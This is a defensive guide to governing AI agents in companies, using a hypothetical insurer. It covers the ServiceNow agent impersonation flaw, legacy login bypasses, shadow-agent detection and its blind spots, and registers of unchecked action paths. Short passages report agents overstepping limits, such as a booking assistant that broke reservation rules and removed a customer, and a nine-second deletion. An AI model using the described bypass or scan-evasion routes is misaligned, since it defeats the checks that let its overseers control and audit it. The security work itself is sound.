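ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed scripts for jobs such as resetting a password. Staff can use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams through an older interface. AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, reports that ServiceNow built its newer interface for AI agents on top of the chatbot's engine. The newer interface required a login before converting each request into the chatbot's format and passing it on, but the older one gave access to the same engine without that login.

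This might have done little harm if the older interface had reliably verified who was calling. But ServiceNow had supplied the connection settings for its AI agents with the same secret for every customer, and those settings matched callers to employees by email address alone, with no second login step. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, someone without a login could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The entry lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

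AppOmni found that any active agent could run through the chatbot if the impersonated user had permission. Companies had generally believed that an agent would run only in the channels where they had deployed it. One of the example agents ServiceNow supplied to every customer could create records in any table. In a demonstration, AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello used it to create an administrator account.

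AppOmni considered the identity weakness fairly minor by itself, since an outsider could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff. It became critical when ServiceNow connected the older interface, which was built for a chatbot with a short list of fixed jobs, to agents that could change almost anything. The old interface was only partly to blame, because the weak settings came with the new agent software.

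A check on the user's permissions would not have helped, because the impersonated administrator had them. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs don't show whether someone has impersonated the user. With a shared service account, an investigator can't tell which program acted, but here the log would have named the wrong person.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, supplied patches to customers who run their own, and removed the example agent. When the details became public in January 2026, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) quotes Costello calling it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. AppOmni has a commercial interest in that description, and the catalogue entry contains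 no such comparison.

### Old email logins and multi-factor authentication

Companies had the same problem with email long before they had AI agents. Many had introduced multi-factor authentication, which asks for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft (2018) explained that older email protocols did not support this. A mail program using one of them sends a name and password, and the protocol has no step in which the server could ask for the code. A company could therefore require codes from all its staff and still have a password-only route into the same mailboxes.

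According to Microsoft, more than 99% of password spray attacks, which try a few common passwords on many accounts, go through legacy authentication protocols. So do more than 97% of credential stuffing attacks, which try passwords stolen from other services. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how often the attacks succeed. *New tools to block legacy authentication in your organization* (Weinert, 2020) explains that attackers prefer these protocols because they can't enforce multifactor authentication.

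Some of the attempts succeeded. *Just How Risky is Legacy Authentication?*, an analysis by Okta, which sells login systems, describes a 2021 campaign in which attackers linked to Iran compromised about 20 organisations this way. It also cites an FBI finding that Russian intelligence had got in by posing as old versions of common mail programs. If a company keeps an interface open for old software, anyone who can imitate that software can use it.

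The closest parallel with agent gateways is Microsoft's Conditional Access, a policy tool that can block logins through the old protocols. According to Simons, a Microsoft executive, fewer than 16% of organisations that had set up policies in it had any that applied to those logins, so the rest had a working policy system that didn't cover an old route.

Closing the route has taken years, mostly because customers still depend on it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Delays Retirement of Basic Authentication for SMTP AUTH* (2026) covers one remaining part, the password-only login that devices and programs use to send email. Microsoft planned to end it in September 2025, moved the shutdown to March and April 2026 after customers objected, and then postponed it again. Under Microsoft's *Updated Exchange Online SMTP AUTH Basic Authentication Deprecation Timeline* (2026), the login will keep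 working as it does now until the end of December 2026, when it will be off by default for existing customers. Microsoft will announce a final date in 2027.

Legacy services include login endpoints as well as email. Varonis' *WS-Trust Autologon Endpoint*, last updated in August 2026, reports that a lockout safeguard from 2018 still doesn't cover a login endpoint Microsoft keeps for Office 2013.

Microsoft's figures are about attackers, and nobody has published equivalent figures for agents. But the same login would also work for an agent. If the insurer's office scanner uses a stored password to email documents, and the agent can read the file containing that password, the agent can send email without using the insurer's policy-controlled tool.

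### When isolation or internal permissions are enough

People who run old systems can reasonably ask why their mainframe needs another check in front of it when it isn't on the internet, only two machines can connect to it, and it has had strict permissions for decades.

Isolation is enough to protect a legacy service if the agent has no route to it, either from the machine the agent runs on or through a program the agent can instruct. Suppose an insurer's old payment interface accepts connections only from the accounts server. That arrangement is sound until somebody installs the agent on the accounts server or gives it a tool that runs there. The firewall rules will not have changed, so a reviewer who reads only those rules will find nothing wrong.

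The old system's internal permissions are enough if it can distinguish the agent from other users and the insurer could tolerate the worst the agent's own login allows. For example, the agent's login might let it enter payments but not release them, while a clerk with a different login reviews and releases each one. The old system then enforces the check itself, holding each payment however the agent submitted it. This fails if the agent uses a shared account that can both enter and release payments, or if payments in a batch file skip the release step.

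Permissions that were safe for people may also be too generous for an agent. A clerk who can change any customer's bank details might change twenty in a day and would stop if something looked odd. The permission didn't need a daily limit because the clerk's pace and judgement limited the changes. Abdelwahab similarly points out that people understand "production" and "staging" to mean different things, even though Railway's API treated them alike. Part of the control depended on the people doing the work, and it was lost when an agent took over.

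A larger incident at Railway in October 2026 shows how isolation can fail at a single service. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who partly escaped from the isolated environment in which Railway builds customers' software, and obtained a build-server credential intended only for completing builds. The attacker tried it on various systems, at first without success, so most of the internal permissions seem to have worked. But the service that scheduled the builds accepted it as proof of a trusted client, and the attacker read records of other builds, including some of the secrets in them. The attacker eventually obtained and decrypted stored secrets from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000.

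The attacker here was an outsider rather than a company's own agent, and Railway doesn't describe the scheduling service as old. But many claims that an old system is safely isolated rest on the same assumption, that anything able to connect with a valid internal credential is authorized to use the system. Railway replaced the credential and restricted which services its build servers could reach. The insurer could do the same for its old payment interface, but it would first have to know which agents are running on the machines that can connect to that interface.

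## Finding the agents

The insurer's official list contains one agent, which processes invoices. But a developer may have installed a coding agent on a laptop, and someone in the claims department may have written a script that calls a model every night. These are shadow agents, which run in an organisation without its approval or knowledge. Until the insurer finds them, it can't tell whether any can reach the old payment interface.

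Official guidance recommends keeping a list of agents but gives little help with filling it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that companies keep a trusted registry, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in it. The comparison requires an independent list of running agents, and the recommendation includes no method for making one.

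The guidance dates from May and is still current, as Canada's edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), was modified on 10 September. Newer American guidance doesn't fill the gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and none of its ten practices is taking an inventory.

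### What counts as one agent

Two people can search the same company for agents and report very different totals because they define an agent differently. Microsoft's Defender, a security product, counts each combination of user, device and type of agent as one agent. If a developer runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one laptop, Defender counts one agent, and it counts a second only if the developer also runs Claude Code on another laptop. This method suits a team that manages laptops, but it can hide important differences, since each folder may connect the agent to different tools.

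*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that connects to a language model, turns the model's output into actions in a loop, and has tools that carry out those actions. A script of a few dozen lines can meet this definition, although an ordinary chat program does not.

Their check of Canale's computer shows how much the total depends on which tools are counted. They found three AI tools running, one used recently, one only installed, and three that had left folders behind after Canale uninstalled them. That computer could therefore add from three to eight tools to a company's total. Even a count of running tools can overstate use, because two of the tools had background services that ran whether or not anyone was using them.

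The insurer should decide what counts as one agent before it starts counting. One entry for each combination of program, login and machine would work, and each entry should include a named owner and the date of last use. The insurer should report the number of different tools separately.

### Where to look

Declared projects are the easiest place to start. Purchase records, supplier contracts and a question to each team will turn up the agents that have a budget and an owner. They will also turn up agents that a supplier runs on the insurer's behalf, which no scan of the insurer's machines could detect. This takes some staff time and misses whatever people forget or prefer not to mention. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, which Canale and Soulis cite, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI.

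Identity logs record logins and new service accounts. App-consent logs record each time an employee lets an outside application read company email or files, along with the permissions granted. Together they work well for finding online assistants that employees have connected to their mailboxes. The insurer probably has these logs already, so the main work is for an analyst to identify which applications contain an agent.

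Identity logs are much worse at finding agents on laptops. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, quotes George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, saying that agents are "using the user's identity". When an agent does this, the log shows only a clerk logging in. Identity logs also miss the use of a key that works at another company, like the Railway token in the PocketOS case, because the key doesn't go through the insurer's login system.

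Cloud and software-service consoles list the agents built on a particular platform. Microsoft's inventory covers agents built with its Copilot Studio and Foundry, agents on some other companies' clouds, and local agents on employees' machines. A console can also show agents that nobody at the company built. ServiceNow's example agent, for instance, came with the product, so it would presumably have appeared in a console but not on anyone's list of projects.

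A console won't identify an agent written as an ordinary program on a rented server. Using a console may also require extra licences. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents*, a customer needs either an Agent 365 licence or two other licences, and must opt in to preview features. The insurer would have to repeat this process for each supplier whose software can host agents, and find someone with administrator access to that software.

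Network logs can reveal connections to AI services from any machine on the company's network, including machines with no security software. Companies usually match the logs against a catalogue of known applications. Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft's catalogue has more than 31,000 applications, and that Microsoft's product can't discover any application outside it. Network logs also don't identify the program that made a connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they call the same AI provider.

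Network monitoring can miss agents because laptops used at home may bypass the company's network, and a model running on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic. Researchers can often identify an agent from the size and timing of its encrypted messages, but this requires trained classifiers and equipment on the network, and it gives only a probability that an agent is present, without identifying the user. Even ordinary logging costs money for storage and for software that routes traffic from home laptops through the company's proxy.

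Endpoints, the laptops and other machines that people or programs work on, provide the most detail. Microsoft's Defender discovers more than 20 supported local agents on Windows and macOS. According to Microsoft, each record can include the user, the device, when Defender first detected the agent and any MCP servers the agent uses. The record also includes the agent's "auto-approve" status, which helps to show whether it acts without asking the user. But discovery based on a list of products misses home-made agents, and it works only on machines that the enterprise manages. The enterprise also has to pay for licences and deployment, and consider the privacy of the people it monitors.

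Searching code repositories can reveal home-made agents before they run. The insurer can look for libraries that connect programs to models, addresses of AI services, and files that configure MCP servers. This complements an endpoint scan, because Canale and Soulis's scanner doesn't read MCP settings stored inside a project's own folder. The search misses scripts that aren't in a repository. It takes little effort to run, but someone has to read the results, which include many abandoned experiments.

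Scheduled jobs are worth searching for separately because their entries stay in the scheduler after the jobs finish. If the claims department's script runs for five seconds at 2 a.m., a scan will almost certainly miss it, but the schedule will still list it. The job's name may not show whether the script calls a model, so someone needs to open the script and check. This search requires administrator access to every server with its own scheduler, and it will miss scripts that people start by hand.

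This order runs roughly from cheap to expensive. The insurer could also work backwards from the old payment interface by listing every program that connected to it in the past month and asking who runs each one. That would quickly find the agents already using the riskiest route, but not agents that could connect and haven't yet.

### Why behaviour alone does not identify an agent

Home-made agents are the hardest to find on an endpoint because they have no product name or installer. An obvious solution is to look for programs that keep a connection open to an outside service and run commands between messages, as agents do.

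Canale and Soulis argue that a scanner can't reliably detect agents from behaviour alone. They divide what a scanner can observe into behaviour and identity. Behaviour includes the processes a program starts and the number and timing of its connections. Identity includes the names of the program and of the services it contacts. For any agent, someone could write a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A rule that uses only behaviour must give the same answer for both, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the twin.

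Canale and Soulis concede that the logic is trivial. Its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs come close to being twins, and a developer's computer has many. A package installer, for example, can download files over an encrypted connection while running commands.

The test used one Windows laptop and 12 synthetic agents. Most kept a connection open to a real AI service and every few seconds sent a harmless command to a shell, a program that runs typed commands. They used invalid keys, so no model replied. The agents differed in programming language and how they reached a model. One used a simulated local model, one controlled a web browser, and one ran under the name "updater.exe".

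The bench also had three AI components that weren't agents: a program that loaded a module named like model-running software, a standalone MCP server, and a program that contacted a model but had no tools. The nine harmless workloads were three twins, five ordinary developer tasks and a case that an earlier version of the detector had misclassified. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times as an ordinary user and five times as an administrator.

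They compared their program, Agent Detector, with three simpler methods. One looked for known program names, and the other two were behavioural rules. The first rule flagged any script interpreter, or similar program, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The second flagged any program that met those two conditions. The table gives the results for an ordinary user and counts a detection if it occurred in at least three of the five runs.

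| Method | Agents detected, of 12 | AI components flagged, of 3 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of interpreters | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. On the laptop's real software, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows Explorer. Both rules missed the agent with the local model and the one that controlled a browser.

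Agent Detector first checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service, using a catalogue of 184 entries, and then whether that program has started a shell. It also looks for 39 known tools and reads settings, installation records and Windows's history of recently run programs.

The result for the twins is convincing because each twin differed from its agent only in the service it contacted. But richer rules might do better than the two simple ones. For instance, a model's reply arrives in small pieces, and a rule could test for that pattern. Canale and Soulis leave this for future work.

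The perfect score for Agent Detector is much weaker evidence. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and when run as an administrator, it detected only 11. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases. Every scan ran within seconds of the agent starting, when the agent was easiest to identify. Canale and Soulis say the bench is too small to rank detectors.

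### What a periodic scan misses

Agent Detector failed on three further cases that Canale and Soulis chose to probe its limits. One agent reached its model through a relay, a service that passes requests on under an unrelated name. The relay wasn't in the catalogue, and the script contained the relay's address, so the scanner had no setting to find. Another agent ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. The last ran inside WSL 2, a Linux environment on Windows whose programs don't appear in the main system's list.

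Agent Detector can also miss AI services that share internet addresses with unrelated websites. It identifies them from Windows's temporary record of the names that programs have looked up. For the services tested, entries lasted at most one to five minutes. An agent that keeps one connection open for an hour doesn't look up the name again, so an hourly scan will usually miss it. In a test with 12 such connections, each kept open for six minutes, only 168 of 288 scans identified the service.

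Agents that connect intermittently are also easy to miss. Canale and Soulis tested one that called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Scanning at random moments, they detected it in 15 of 40 scans (38%, 95% confidence interval 23% to 54%).

If each scan has a one-in-three chance of detecting the agent and the scans are independent, the chance that six scans all miss it is (2/3)<sup>6</sup>, or about 9%. At the measured detection rate of 38%, that chance is about 6%, and at the two ends of the confidence interval it is 21% and 1%.

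Independence is a strong assumption. In the main bench, the scans fell at nearly the same points in the agent's cycle each time. They detected this agent in three of five runs as an ordinary user and in none of five as an administrator, but the user's privileges did not cause the difference. Scanning at random times would avoid this problem.

The calculation also applies only while the agent is working. Suppose an agent at the insurer works for ten minutes each afternoon, and the insurer scans once at a random moment in every hour. A scan has a one in six chance of falling within those ten minutes and, if it does, a one in three chance of detecting the agent. After six working days, the insurer would still have about a 71% chance of having missed it.

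More frequent scans would help and take little computing time. One scan took about 0.15 seconds, and scanning every five minutes would use only about two minutes of processor time a day. Continuous logging of programs and connections would be better for short-lived agents, though it produces far more data to store. Most of the work is keeping the catalogue current. While writing the paper, Canale and Soulis discovered that an earlier version of the catalogue lacked one of the address ranges that Anthropic publishes for its own service.

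### How many agents companies have

In September 2026, at the launch of a CrowdStrike product for finding and controlling agents, the company's president, Michael Sentonas, described a large customer that had approved 300 agents. The product found 18,000 active on the customer's endpoints. Columbus reports that the total included the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro, and that CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI.

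The gap may be smaller than it sounds. If every installation counted as an agent, a company with 6,000 developers who each had three coding tools would have 18,000 agents. If the 300 were approved tools or projects and the 18,000 were installations, the two figures would not be comparable. The case does show that the customer's approved list fell far short of what was on its machines, but one customer chosen for a sales presentation is weak evidence about other companies.

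CrowdStrike has also told investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee. It attributed this to outside research it did not identify, so nobody can check what the research counted, and the figure is best ignored.

Canale and Soulis cite two figures from Snyk, which sells security tools for software developers. Snyk examined almost 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of the developers had installed at least one MCP server. It also reports that security teams know of roughly a third of their organisation's "real AI footprint". The first figure measures something definite, but an MCP server isn't an agent and developers aren't typical employees. The second comes from customers of Snyk's own discovery product, who may have bought it because they already suspected a problem.

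There is also an argument that the numbers will grow quickly. Agents can write scripts, schedule jobs and set up MCP servers, and some of those creations may be agents that create more. Canale and Soulis express this as a model:

X<sub>t+1</sub> = (1 − δ + σφ)X<sub>t</sub> + ρA<sub>t</sub>

X<sub>t</sub> is the number of unapproved tools and scripts in month t. A share δ of them disappears each month because the company removes them or people abandon them. A fraction φ of the tools and scripts are agents, and each agent creates σ new tools or scripts a month. A<sub>t</sub> is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and each of them creates ρ tools or scripts a month.

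Suppose the insurer has 100 unapproved items, of which 20 are agents that each create one new item every two months. That adds ten items a month. If only five disappear each month, the total grows by 5% a month even if employees create nothing. Growth is exponential whenever agents add items faster than items disappear (σφ > δ). If 15 disappear each month instead, the total settles at a level that depends on how much employees create. With Canale and Soulis's illustrative figures, that level is still ten items per employee.

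This is an argument about what could happen. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and they don't claim that any organisation has passed the threshold. The exponential growth follows from the form of the equation, which leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of useful tasks. The insurer could make the model more useful by recording whether a person or an agent created each item it finds. After a few months, those records would give it a rough value for σφ.

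### Estimating how many remain unfound

The insurer can estimate how many agents it has missed by comparing two sources. Suppose its endpoint scan finds 120 agents, its network logs show 80, and 48 are in both. The insurer then knows of 120 + 80 − 48 = 152 different agents.

The endpoint scan found 48 of the 80 agents in the network logs, or 60%. If the 120 agents it found overall are also 60% of the total, there are 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 agents, of which 48 appear in neither the scan nor the logs. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. With samples this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere between about 170 and 225.

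The method assumes that being in one source makes an agent no more or less likely to be in the other. This tends not to hold for agents, because network logs and endpoint scanners both rely on catalogues of known AI services. Both are likely to miss an agent that uses an unknown relay and to find well-known products. The overlap is then larger than it would be for independent sources, so the estimate is too low.

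In an extreme case, the insurer might also have 100 home-made agents that neither source can detect. The two lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be 200, but the true total would be 300.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the two sources name the same agent differently and the insurer fails to match 12 of the 48 shared agents, the overlap falls to 36 and the estimate rises to about 267. Two sources that cover different kinds of agent, such as a cloud console and a laptop scan, will also have little overlap, however thorough they are. The insurer should therefore compare sources that could both have found the same agents, and check the matches by hand. It can then treat 200 as a probable minimum.

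A random sample provides a better test. The insurer could choose 50 employees at random and go through their machines, scripts and online accounts with them. If this turned up 20 agents and only eight were already on the list, the list would be about 40% complete, much worse than the 76% implied by 152 out of 200. Employees can still hide things, and 20 agents is a small sample. But the interviews don't depend on a catalogue, so they can find agents that the automated sources all miss.

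### Blocking agents or informing their users

Once the insurer finds an unapproved agent, it can block the agent or tell the user about the rules. Microsoft (2026) offers some customers policies that block common ways of running OpenClaw, a personal agent. Agent Detector notifies the user without blocking anything. Its notice lists the tools it has found and links to the company's AI policy, and the user has to acknowledge it. The notice returns at every hourly scan while the unapproved agent is still there.

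Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know that a policy exists. If a company blocks the agent, they may move to a personal laptop or a website, where the company can no longer detect their activity. This is plausible, especially since so many employees already hide their AI use, but the bench didn't test how people respond. The paper also cites a model by Bello and Hastings in which banning employees' own AI tools left almost as much risk as the baseline policy. That result depends on the model's assumptions about behaviour.

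People who see the same notice every hour will probably stop reading it, a danger Canale and Soulis recognize. The recorded acknowledgement doesn't prove that anyone read the notice, since another program running under the user's login could create the same record. A notice also doesn't stop an agent in the meantime, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

The insurer can respond differently on different systems. It could inform people who use coding agents on their laptops, and help them register the agent or switch to an approved one. At the payment system, it could follow the Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice and refuse any agent that isn't in the registry. An employee whose agent is refused there has little reason to run it from a personal laptop instead, because it still couldn't make payments.

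The payment system can refuse unregistered agents only if it can recognise them, so each agent needs its own login. An agent that uses a clerk's login will look like the clerk. Registration also has to include a decision about whether to allow the agent. In a demonstration that Columbus describes, CrowdStrike's product discovered an engineer's agent and registered it automatically. This is convenient for building an inventory, but if the payment system accepts every registered agent, automatic registration would let in the shadow agents that the registry was meant to keep out.

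Whichever response it chooses, the insurer should tell its staff about the scans before they begin, because an hourly record of running agents soon shows when each person works. Canale and Soulis note that French law requires employers to tell employees about such monitoring in advance, and employers with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council. They recommend a first phase without notices, to find out how many false alarms the scanner produces. The insurer should tell staff about that phase too, because people who discover a secret scan will be less willing to declare agents the scanner missed.

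## Listing what each agent can do and where it is checked

Suppose the insurer's search found an agent in the claims department, and the insurer decided to keep it. The team that built the agent says it answers customers' questions about their claims and keeps the claim files up to date. A reviewer who read only that description would expect the agent to read claims, edit them and send emails. The insurer routes all three through its gateway. But the agent also makes payments and changes the bank details of the people the insurer pays, and nothing checks either action.

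To find actions like these, the insurer needs a register that lists what each agent could do to the company's systems, every path it could use to do it, and whether a check covers that path.

### Starting from credentials and connections

The register should start from each agent's credentials and network connections, which determine what it can do, rather than from its stated purpose. It also has to include every function of each connected tool. OpenAI warns that a tool connection isn't permission to use all of the tool's functions, but an agent may use them anyway.

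For each credential, the reviewer finds out which systems accept it and what it allows there, including folder permissions and any logins saved in files the agent can read. The reviewer should get this from each system's permission settings, since a developer may leave things out of a tool's description. The reviewer also lists the addresses the agent's machine can reach, because some services accept requests without a login.

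The next step is to list the changes the agent could make in each system and the information it could disclose from it, then trace every path to each of these effects. The 15 paths that Toyoda and colleagues identified make a good checklist for this.

Each path gets one of four marks. A "checked" path crosses an enforcement point, and a "blocked" path is closed by a firewall or similar barrier. An "unchecked" path works but crosses no enforcement point. "Unknown" means nobody has established which of the other three applies.

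The claims agent takes 60,000 actions a month, of seven types:

| Action | Path | Actions a month | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a claim | Claims tool, through the gateway | 40,000 | checked |
| Update a claim | Claims tool, through the gateway | 9,000 | checked |
| Send an email | Email tool, through the gateway | 6,000 | checked |
| Read a policy record | Shared account on an old policy system | 4,500 | unchecked |
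| Make a payment | Old payment interface | 400 | unchecked |
| Change a payee's bank details | Batch file | 60 | unchecked |
| Download a file | Script's direct internet connection | 40 | unchecked |

The payee changes would be the easiest to miss because the agent has no tool for them and no login to the payee list. It only has permission to save files in a certain folder, but every night another program reads those files and updates the payee list under its own login.

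These are the types of action the agent took last month. Anything else it could do needs a row too, with a count of zero. For example, the script has only used its internet connection to download price lists for car parts, but it could also send data out.

A hypothetical case from the Australian Cyber Security Centre illustrates why the credential matters more than the tool. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, one that a reviewer would have called low-risk if they had assessed it by itself, and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the actions appear to come from a trusted agent.

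### What a register entry contains

OpenAI recommends that an inventory of agents record each one's owner, business purpose, reachable systems and data, and possible actions. A register of actions needs more detail, with a separate entry for each path. The entry for the payee changes might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and its owner | Claims agent; head of claims |
| System and its owner | Payee list; finance systems manager |
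| Credential or connection | Permission to save files in the import folder |
| Effect | Future payments go to a different bank account |
| Path | File saved in the folder; nightly program imports it |
| Mark | Unchecked |
| Actions a month | 60, from the import program's log |
| Reversibility | Finance can restore the old details but may not recover money already sent |
| Evidence | Folder permissions and import log, reviewed 3 December; no matching entries in the gateway's log |

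The entry names two owners because the head of claims can change the agent but probably can't change the import program.

The effect should describe what happens in the system at the end of the path. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, a proposal for making separate agent controls work together, give an example in which a policy check approves a payment to a merchant listed under a short name. Another program then converts the name into a bank account number. If that program substitutes an attacker's account, a rule that checks only the action's name will pass it, because the action is still called a payment transfer. "Sends money to a bank account" is therefore a better description of the effect than "calls the payment tool".

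*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes each effect with ten fields, including the person or program responsible, the operation, the recipient, the quantity and the class of data. Every field must have a value, even if it is "none". The insurer should copy this rule, because an empty "recipient" field could mean that the action has no recipient or that nobody checked.

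Each entry should say who can undo an action's effect, how long they have, and what they can't recover, not just whether the action is reversible. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The gym's staff could perhaps have put the customer back, but only if they had noticed in time. Even when reading data changes nothing in the system, nobody can undo the disclosure if the agent passes that data to an outsider.

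OpenAI also suggests asking what the worst outcome is that an agent can complete before someone or something else has to make a decision. For the payee changes, that depends on how many changes one file can contain. Normal use is 60 changes a month, but a single file might be able to change every payee on the list.

The evidence field records why the reviewer chose the mark. Toyoda and colleagues require this too, and their framework attaches the relevant source files to each prediction about what a control can check. It also treats a control's own log as a claim and compares it with an independent record from the operating system. If no such record exists, it labels the result "self-reported and unverified". The insurer can use the same label for any mark that rests only on the gateway's log or a supplier's documentation, until someone tests the running system.

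Many insurers already have some of this information. New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies (*NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 §500.13*, reproduced by eol.network) requires an inventory that tracks, where applicable, each system's owner, location, sensitivity, end-of-support date and target recovery time. EU rules (*Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, reproduced by Advisera) also require records of the links between systems and each system's exposure to outside networks. These records are a good place to find system owners and forgotten connections. But the entry for the old payment interface could have all five New York fields filled in and still not show that an agent can make payments through it.

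The register also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that an update can add a write action to a connector that was previously read-only, and recommends keeping the new action unavailable until its owner has reviewed it. *DORA033*, a question put to the EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, quotes EU law requiring all but the smallest financial companies to assess the risks of their legacy systems at least once a year, and before and after connecting technologies, applications or systems. Giving an agent a login to an old policy system would arguably count as connecting it.

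### Why "unknown" counts as unchecked

Suppose a supplier updates the claims tool and nobody knows whether claim updates still go through the gateway. The reviewer changes their mark from "checked" to "unknown". The insurer could then calculate its coverage, meaning the share of actions that are checked, in three ways:

| Treatment of the 9,000 claim updates | Calculation | Coverage by volume |
|---|---|---|
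| Count them as checked | 55,000 ÷ 60,000 | 91.7% |
| Leave them out | 46,000 ÷ 51,000 | 90.2% |
| Count them as unchecked | 46,000 ÷ 60,000 | 76.7% |

Leaving unknown paths out of the score hardly changes it, even though the insurer has lost track of 9,000 actions a month. It also discourages a team from investigating, because a path found to be unchecked would lower the score. If unknown paths count as unchecked, investigating them can raise the score but not lower it.

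Not knowing of an unchecked path is weak evidence that none exists, particularly when nobody has looked for one. The same caution applies to single actions. In Zhu and Wang's system, each completed action should produce a receipt from the system it changed. If an action may have gone ahead but no valid receipt arrives, they record the outcome as "indeterminate" rather than assuming that nothing happened.

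This rule will sometimes make the insurer's position look worse than it is, since the claim updates may have gone through the gateway all along. The register should therefore keep "unknown" as a separate mark, even though the calculation treats it as unchecked. Tracing an unknown path might take an afternoon, while an unchecked path may need months of work on an old system.

Paths that Toyoda and colleagues list as "depends" will start as unknown, until the reviewer finds out how the company has connected its software.

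### Three measures of coverage

With the claim updates marked as checked again, the insurer can measure the claims agent's coverage by volume, by type and by impact.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 55,000 of 60,000 actions | 91.7% |
| Type | 3 of 7 types of action | 43% |
| Impact | 0 of 460 actions that pay money or change a payee | 0% |

All three figures are correct, but a manager who received only the first would probably think that the work was nearly finished.

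Coverage by volume mostly measures how often the agent performs routine actions. If the agent started reading every claim twice, it would take 100,000 actions a month and the gateway would check 95,000 of them. Coverage would rise to 95%, but every payment would still be unchecked. Volume can help with other tasks, such as estimating how many requests a gateway must handle or noticing that a large share of the agent's work has moved to another path.

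The insurer also needs sources other than the gateway to calculate the total. The gateway's log contains 55,000 actions, all of them checked, so a report based only on that log would show 100% coverage. The insurer has to get the other 5,000 from the old systems, the import program and the network logs. Even then, the count of 4,500 policy-record reads is partly an estimate, because the old system's log identifies only the shared account.

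Coverage by type gives a rare action the same weight as a common one, which makes the gaps easier to see. But the score depends on how the reviewer divides up the actions. If the reviewer splits emails into "emails to customers" and "emails to garages", coverage rises from 3 of 7 (43%) to 4 of 8 (50%) without any change to the system. The insurer should settle its list of types before calculating the score, and explain any later change.

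Coverage by impact is the most useful of the three for deciding whether the agent is safe to run, but it requires a judgement about which effects are serious. The insurer might reasonably count emails as serious, since an email can disclose a customer's medical details. The gateway would then check 6,000 of 6,460 serious actions, or 93%, and that figure would largely hide the unchecked payments. Reporting each kind of serious effect separately is better because it shows that all the emails are checked but none of the payments or payee changes are.

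### A coverage score that includes monitoring

Other people use "coverage" to mean something different. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, propose a method for combining a company's policies on agents, and a score for how much those policies address. They start with a list of security items, such as types of threat, parts of an agent and categories in published standards. An item counts as covered if at least one control enforces a rule about it, monitors it or records it for audit:

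coverage = items with at least one such control ÷ all items

This is a sensible way to find threats that a design has ignored altogether, but a poor way to measure whether anything can stop an agent, because a log entry counts as much as a block. Suppose the insurer applied the formula to its seven types of action. If the old policy system, the payment interface and the import program all keep logs, the score would be 6 of 7. Logging direct downloads too would raise it to 7 of 7, although the gateway would still check only three types and the agent could make the same payments as before.

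Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge this limit: "Coverage is not proof of security." Their design has a control for every family of items on the list, but in their tests it let 44 of 842 unsafe actions go ahead without restriction. It did worst on attempts to escape a sandbox or reach a forbidden network, intervening in 34 of 43. The tests used the developers' own system and workload, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

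The causes of the failures matter more for a register. They included incomplete descriptions of tools, wrongly labelled documents, missing risk labels and out-of-date records about services. Tripathi and colleagues express the general point as an inequality:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts are wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed | facts are right)

Better policy logic reduces only the last term. The "facts" are the information the check receives about the action, such as the type of data and the risk of the tool. If the insurer supplies these facts from its register, a wrong entry can cause a wrong decision even when the gateway works correctly.

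### Errors that make a register look better than it is

The most common shortcut is to list only the agent's tools. The claims agent has two tools on the gateway, one for reading and updating claims and one for sending email, so the register would have two rows, both checked. It would miss the other four types of action, which come from a shared login, an interface that predates the gateway, a folder permission and an open internet connection. In the PocketOS case, too, the dangerous item was a token in a file rather than a tool.

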